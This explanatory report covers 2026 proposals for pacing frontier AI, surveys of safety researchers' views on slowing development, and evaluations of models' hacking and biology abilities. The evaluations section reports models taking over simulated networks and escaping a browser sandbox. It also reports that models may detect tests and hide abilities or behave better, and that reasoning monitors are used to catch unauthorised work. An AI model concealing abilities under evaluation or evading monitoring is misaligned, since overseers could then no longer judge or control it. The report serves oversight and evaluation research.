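### Five principles for American law

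Anthropic had already published ideas for legislation in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company said that transparency laws, which require developers to describe their safety practices, were no longer enough. It wanted developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. The framework also included authority to block risky models.

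Part 2 of Amodei's essay extends that framework to the period before a model goes on sale. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, which would apply to companies building models at or near the frontier:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a model before its general release, and also when they begin training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
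2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Developers would give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
4. After training a model with greatly improved abilities, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
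5. If a model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the matching standards for safety and security, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

The fifth principle would turn capability thresholds from company promises into law. Unlike the second, it doesn't require a test to find something wrong. Once a model reached a threshold, its developer would need the protections set for that threshold, even if the model had behaved perfectly so far.

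The waiting period is the most unusual idea on the list. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving its own code, design and training and builds its successors without human involvement. Suppose a new model doubles its developer's research speed. Without a waiting period, the developer can use it to build the next model as soon as training ends, and that model can speed up work on the one after. A 90-day wait limits this to about four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, even if the work itself takes no time. The wait also gives human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build another.

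Under the rule, a developer could still use older models to help build the next one, so the wait would remove only the extra speed that the newest model provides. Because the rule applies to large gains in ability, a company might also split one large gain into several small ones. A regulator would then have to decide when small gains add up to a large one.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research. The technology blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, so outsiders can't tell whether it is following the rule. Embedded evaluators could check, if they had enough access. The same critic scorns Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. The 14-day trial avoids that problem because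 Anthropic doesn't have to wait for its rivals.

Thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much effect. It is hard to write a rule for risk reports that a reluctant company can't satisfy on paper, and the leading labs already test their models before release. The principles' effect would depend on who judges the reports and tests, and on what happens after a bad result. According to thezvi, Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and keeps another as its real policy.

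Amodei also argues in Part 2 that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter, and that complying with it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. Before Part 2 appeared, somebody leaked a draft bill of Anthropic's that would have overridden a good deal of state law. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the draft seemed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI while setting an extremely high bar for the federal government to do so. Part 2 is much closer to what the critics wanted, but it is an outline, and the leaked draft is a reminder that a company's bill can be weaker than the principles it endorses.

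None of the five principles would pause AI development in general. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too. Thezvi therefore wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and suspects he would not. The answer matters because he might support a treaty only if his objection is to a one-sided pause, not to pausing at all.

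### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Amodei's waiting period would limit how quickly models can improve, while OpenAI's proposals would cap their capability until developers meet some condition. Such a cap requires a measure of capability that every developer can use.

Pachocki's candidate is perplexity. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it does on text that it did not see in training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same thing as a model's cross-entropy loss:

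log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(correct token), over all N tokens

Lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2 and its log-perplexity would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms as is usual. On average, it would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

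The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures Pachocki disclosed. The percentages below come from applying the formula to those figures.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
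| 0.68 to 0.70 (still to come) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small steps in prediction came with very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities in a form that nobody designed, and that later stages of training mainly draw them out. He says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for the right abilities.

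This is why he ties a limit to a general measure of progress. A test for hacking skill will not detect a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, but a limit on perplexity could stop a developer before its models reach a level where such abilities seem likely. He also thinks that time is short, because AI systems doing AI research could produce a large, rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI will help with safety work too, but he doubts that safety will keep up.

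Pachocki would base the first common limit on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could pass it after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits could follow. However, Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki set neither the first limit nor a date for it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, also notes that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

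Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting the next token for its own sake. The score also leaves out progress after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable. The lowest possible score is unknown, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that limit, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger and larger gains in intelligence.

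The omission of later training may be the most serious of these. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now. But developers who reached it could go back to improving their models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

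Comparing labs is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the curve. The researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a fairly small amount of text. Still, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on it allows stronger models every year, whereas a fixed limit on perplexity would not loosen in that way.

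Altman and Brockman took up the idea of thresholds in their post of 30 November. According to OpenAI, there should also be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Pachocki's limit would end once researchers could monitor a model well enough, but a limit relative to people might have to stay in place long after that.

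According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged on X that this was "not a natural position" for him and called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. There are few details so far, and his post does not specify a ceiling or who would enforce one. He leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Perplexity alone cannot be used to answer that question, because it ranks models against one another and does not measure how far a model is from a person. OpenAI says it would use other evaluations as well.

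Altman and Brockman also don't ask for a slowdown today in the post, and consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. This is a strong promise in principle, but people could tell that a company had broken it only if they had agreed beforehand on what surrendering control would look like.

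### A ten-year pause and an immediate stop

Limits that depend on developers' promises can fail as soon as one developer changes its mind. In an October working paper, Fithian, Holliday and other academics try to avoid this by basing a pause on hardware instead. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models.

The plan relies on a difference between training a model and running it. Training repeatedly changes the model's weights, or parameters, and takes a great deal of memory and fast connections between thousands of chips. Running a finished model doesn't change its weights. Today's general-purpose AI chips can do both jobs, but engineers can design a chip for running models that would be close to useless for training. In the extreme case, they could build a particular model's weights into the circuits, where training could never change them.

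A hardware pause would take longer to reverse than a company's promise, because a data centre full of chips takes a long time to replace. The replacement would also be hard to hide.

The main difficulty is that companies already own an enormous number of training chips. Introducing new chips would not restrict those, so somebody would have to monitor them, collect them or wait for them to wear out. Every country able to make advanced chips would also have to take part. If the new chips ran only approved models, whoever approved the models would hold a lot of power over what people may use. If engineers fixed a model's weights in the circuits, its developer could no longer correct a fault by retraining it.

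Ralston's plea for an immediate stop, published on 18 November, does not require new hardware. Its simplicity is an advantage, since nobody has to define superintelligence or agree on a score. But it depends on every developer accepting it, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

Lifland's plan deals with that possibility by letting American developers resume development slowly if China refuses to join an international slowdown. That makes it easier for the United States to begin a pause, but it may also let China end the pause by refusing. Chinese leaders would know that their refusal would restart American development, and they might prefer that to a deal if they thought they could win the race.

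### Responses from the American and Chinese governments

Most of these plans depend on governments, but the American government turned down the request to slow AI. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump did accept some oversight. On 29 September he and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint describes it as industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The companies also promised under the accord to develop safety standards, and Altman has suggested that they could discuss perplexity as part of that work. Amodei's five principles, unlike the accord, would require Congress to act.

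The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. The hotline can help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but neither learns from it how quickly the other is training new models, so it provides little of what the employees had asked for in July.

The Chinese response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto says that Xi Jinping called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and exclude China from AI governance. The first complaint had some basis, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while urging the United States to deny it advanced chips, and he had said openly that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

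An attack in a party newspaper is limited evidence of what China's government would accept in private, and China did agree to the hotline. But the third step of Amodei's plan includes export controls, which he regards as protection for the American lead during a slowdown. The Global Times objected to those controls, so they are one of the main obstacles to carrying out the plan.

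## How many AI safety researchers support slowing or stopping?

Probably more than half of alignment researchers want AI development to go more slowly, but the evidence is limited. In the most direct survey, from spring 2024, more than 60% of about 125 alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of safety researchers about the proposals of 2026. Among AI researchers in general, about as many prefer faster progress as slower.

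### Alignment researchers in 2024

The 60% figure comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio is a company that does some alignment research, and EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find ways to do the most good. The company posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible person who completed it. Respondents rated statements such as "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". AE Studio reports agreement with this statement as more than 60% in one place and "roughly two-thirds" in another.

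The 125 respondents were not a random sample, because all of them had seen the post and chosen to answer. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been in the low fifties or about 70%.

The statement also joins two policies with "or", so someone who wants the labs to go at half speed and someone who wants every large training run stopped tomorrow could both agree with it. When a reader raised this, the survey team accepted that the statement can't separate the two groups. They had wanted to know whether alignment researchers thought the rapid pace of AI progress was acceptable. The result is decent evidence that most respondents did not, but it doesn't show how many wanted a pause.

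The statement also doesn't specify who would do the slowing. That could matter a lot. AE Studio used respondents' personality and moral values to predict their answers to this statement, and the most useful predictor was how much they valued liberty. The company suggested asking next how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause. Some people who agreed with the original statement might well reject that.

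Most of the respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for at least two years. One reader who gave up on the questionnaire because of its length suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. These answers show that most respondents worked in the field, but a lab is listed even if only one of its employees took part. The survey is therefore better evidence about younger researchers who read LessWrong than about the senior staff of frontier labs.

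*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) quotes two more statements from the same survey. One was "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." The other was that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". Respondents generally disagreed with both, but predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

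So most of these researchers wanted AI to slow down, and most were willing to do alignment work that might speed it up. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were already advancing so quickly that alignment research would add little to the pace. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about their reasons. The first statement is also very strict, since almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A person could reject it and still want researchers to avoid work that is likely to advance capabilities. Two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear.

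Alignment researchers in this survey misjudged their colleagues' views on several questions, including how soon those colleagues expected AGI. This is a reason to be careful with claims like MIRI's that many people in the field privately agree with it. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. Those who now expect it sooner may have changed their minds about slowing down, so the survey's result on that question may be out of date.

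### Interviews with safety experts

*Big Picture AI Safety* can give the impression that more safety researchers oppose a pause than support one. It reports on 17 interviews that Euan McLean conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, in which he asked what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Three interviewees thought advocating a pause was bad, and one favoured a pause.

This does not show that researchers are three to one against, because the subject never came up with the other 13, who could hold any view. Opponents of the pause campaign also had an obvious chance to mention it when asked about mistakes, while supporters had to bring it up elsewhere.

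People can object to a campaign for a pause without wanting AI to go faster. However, at least one of the three interviewees who complained about such advocacy, Nora Belrose, also opposed pausing itself. More interviewees, five of the 17, thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that these companies have arguably brought AGI closer and fuelled a race.

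McLean wanted to interview people with varied opinions and backgrounds, preferably senior ones, but was limited to those he could easily reach. He approached people at MIRI, but none were available, so the interviews left out some of the people most likely to support a halt.

### Leaders at a 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

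The organisers asked about risk, timelines and where money and people should go, but not about the speed of AI development. In the closest question, respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

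The four favourites are weak evidence of support for slowing AI, because people who want a slowdown and people who want stricter safety testing without one would both need more of all four. One respondent said that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have had its own category and deserved "much more" effort, but the other respondents had no direct way to agree or disagree.

One critic also objected to how attendees were chosen, saying that the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them essays by prominent people with those ideas, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and similar risks. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the essays, which may be true but doesn't address the complaint about invitations.

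Another reader named five groups with distinct views, including MIRI, the people around PauseAI, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. If MIRI and PauseAI were among the underrepresented groups, the survey would underestimate support for a halt. On the other hand, people who think AI is fairly harmless rarely become AI safety leaders, so no survey of such leaders will include many of them.

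How a survey recruits people can greatly change its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Small changes in wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

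### AI researchers in general

The largest surveys have clearer samples, but most of their respondents are not safety researchers. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay in favour of thinking about a slowdown, has led a series of these surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

For the 2023 round of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of them (2,778 people) took part. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". The instructions were to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally."

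Researchers answered the next round in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that this round repeated the question about speed. This time 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied.

| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
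| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% | 34% |

The 25% is Portfolio's 34% total for slower progress minus the "much slower" answers. The published figures for 2024 add to only 97%. The group preferring slower progress hardly changed in size, but more of its members now want it much slower.

Over the same period, these researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio. While 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, only 34% wanted AI to progress more slowly, so at least 17% saw that much risk but did not prefer slower progress. Far more respondents, 72%, wanted more safety research, up slightly from 70% in 2023. Wanting more safety research is therefore a weak sign that someone wants AI to slow down.

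The instruction about all projects slowing equally removes the worry that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones, so some people who chose "slower" might oppose a law that applied only to American companies. Some who chose "faster" may want cures for diseases sooner but still accept a pause if a model behaved dangerously.

Even so, alignment researchers seem much more likely than AI researchers in general to support slowing down. More than 60% of AE Studio's respondents supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Eight months later, in December 2024, only 9% of AI researchers chose "much slower", the closest option in their survey. The wording of the two questions could explain some of this, but hardly a sixfold difference.

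Response rates of 10% and 15% leave the surveys open to considerable bias. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round for participation bias in the journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Such a check can compare respondents' careers or countries with those of people who didn't reply, but it can't recover the opinions of those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Staff of frontier labs are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because their employers publish less and less in the venues where Grace's team found people to survey.

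For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and academics were more doubtful than lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Researchers can therefore be very worried about AI and still reject a slowdown, either because the danger seems far off or because the slowdown itself seems dangerous.

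### Polls from late 2026

These surveys all predate the arguments of autumn 2026. Between 1 and 9 October, a few weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

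A month later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If this is the same poll, the two figures are consistent, because the larger one also includes people who wanted development to stop. They would make up more than a tenth of the sample.

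Opinion may have moved sharply since 2024, but comparing the two surveys isn't enough to show that it has. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten points even for a random sample. Cybernews also asked about frontier AI in particular, while Grace's team asked about AI progress as a whole. Someone who wants faster progress in medical AI and slower progress at OpenAI could answer the two questions differently without having changed their mind.

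### Why signatures don't settle it

The open letters and statements have far more signatories than any of these surveys has respondents, but they don't show what share of the field agrees. If 1,000 researchers sign a letter, they could be half of the 2,000 who saw it or 2% of 50,000. The organisers rarely know which is closer to the truth.

A letter also records only signatures, so readers can't tell whether the people who didn't sign disagree, dislike one sentence, fear for their jobs or have never heard of it. Signatures are public, so friends and employers can push people toward or away from signing. Finding out what share of lab employees agree with *Pacing the Frontier* would require surveying a sample of all of them, including those who didn't sign.

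### What a good survey would ask

A good survey would invite people at random from a list of safety researchers compiled from published papers, staff pages and grant records. It would report results separately for lab employees, academics and independent researchers, because a single average depends heavily on how many people from each group reply. Lab employees would also need to be sure that their employers could not see their answers.

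It would then ask about each policy separately:

1. Should frontier labs in your country slow down even if labs elsewhere do not?
2. Should they slow down under an international agreement, if inspectors could check that everyone was complying?
3. Should governments halt the training of models more capable than today's best, and if so, for how long?
4. Should governments prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and what should the conditions be?
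5. If you oppose all of these now, what would a model have to do before you supported one?

The first two questions would separate people who think a slowdown is a bad idea from people who only object to slowing down alone. The fifth would identify people who want to continue for now but would stop later. Existing surveys would probably count them as opponents. The survey team could give random halves of the sample slightly different wordings, as Grace's team did for other questions, to see how much the phrasing matters. They could also ask everyone to guess how their colleagues answered. If most safety researchers supported an international slowdown but wrongly thought they were in the minority, that alone might explain why more of them don't say so publicly.

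## How far are current AI systems from dangerous abilities?

The best AI systems already have dangerous abilities in hacking. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt they completed. The evidence is less clear for biological weapons, automated AI research and AI that acts outside human control.

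People mean different things when they call an AI system dangerous. They may mean that it is able to do serious harm if someone tells it to and supplies the tools, that it tends to do harmful things unasked, or that it has the access it needs to cause harm, such as an internet connection, passwords or a laboratory.

A criminal can cause harm with an obedient model that has the necessary abilities and access, but a model would also need a harmful tendency to cause harm on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for both cases. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, which helps against criminals. It also monitors a model's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised, in case the model misbehaves on its own.

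### How people test for dangerous abilities

The simplest test is a set of questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Frontier models had far surpassed them in biology and were quickly catching up in chemistry.

Answering questions is easier than doing the work, so testers also set practical tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a single skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete dozens of steps in sequence. In biology,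 researchers can give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets.

Failing one of these tests is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing it, because a model that has the ability may still run out of tokens or need a better tool. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter cyber tests to compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that models would do better with more. Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got around them.

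Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model that detects a test could hide an ability or behave better than usual, so low scores on hacking tests and good behaviour during testing are less reassuring.

Companies use capability thresholds to decide how to respond to test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three risks: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model that reaches a threshold can still be released. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days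 later, after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and then delayed parts of the model's development while it improved its protections. This is sensible when tests are slow and models improve quickly, but it means a company may treat a model as dangerous before it has proof. OpenAI could also make the opposite mistake and treat a dangerous model as safe, because it wrote the thresholds, decides whether its own models have reached them, and makes money from releasing the models.

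### Breaking into computer networks

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

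Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier checkpoint. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial control systems and that no model had solved before.

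In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

These ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

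OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns much better defended targets. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

To test Astra, OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws had become public so recently that Astra was unlikely to have seen them in training. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

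GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recent flaws in V8 and Chrome to run arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Irregular, an outside security firm, reported more mixed results. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged a perfect score on tests of simulated network attacks and on separate tests of finding and exploiting flaws, but scored 52% on tests of evading detection, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model's attacks on fully hardened targets failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to breach a fully hardened target, and left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved.

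That is hard to reconcile with a Critical rating, because OpenAI defines that level by attacks on hardened targets. The most likely explanation is that Irregular means something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened". Neither term has a standard definition, so the rating is more informative when it comes with a description of what the model attacked.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is a better test of this. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security company, and did not deliberately include a way to break in. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for attacks. The models had to gain control of the research section by recovering a scrambled version of its administrator's password. AISI told them only the goal and gave them no login details.

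Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
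|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models did original security research along the way. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

The result has several limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, along with some Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to get past the outer defences. AISI still considers the result a minimum, since a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could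 improve it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, which fits Irregular's finding on evasion. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. Many real networks are less secure than the simulation.

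Restricted access therefore limits much of the damage. OpenAI refuses advanced hacking requests in the public versions of these models. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has further filters to catch some of the rest, but an attacker can try many times.

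Those protections won't help once similar models are available as open weights, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found that one recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Haigh expects open models to have abilities like Astra's in 2027.

Attackers are already using AI. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department suffered separate AI-assisted attacks in the period before the Zero Energy result, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). "AI-assisted" could mean that a model planned the whole attack or that it wrote one convincing email, so it is hard to tell from these cases how much the AI contributed.

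### Helping to make biological weapons

The main worry in biology is that a model could help an untrained person make a weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry.

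Some of the evidence for concern comes from AISI's research on novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI help as with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI access could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

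The best evidence on the other side is a trial by Hong and colleagues, who randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate due to AI. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

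The findings are compatible, because a person can write a sound plan and still contaminate the cells. Much laboratory skill is manual, and a chatbot that can't see the bench may be unable to identify what went wrong. This is a real obstacle for someone working alone, but it would matter less for a group that already had a trained biologist and needed help with planning or one difficult step.

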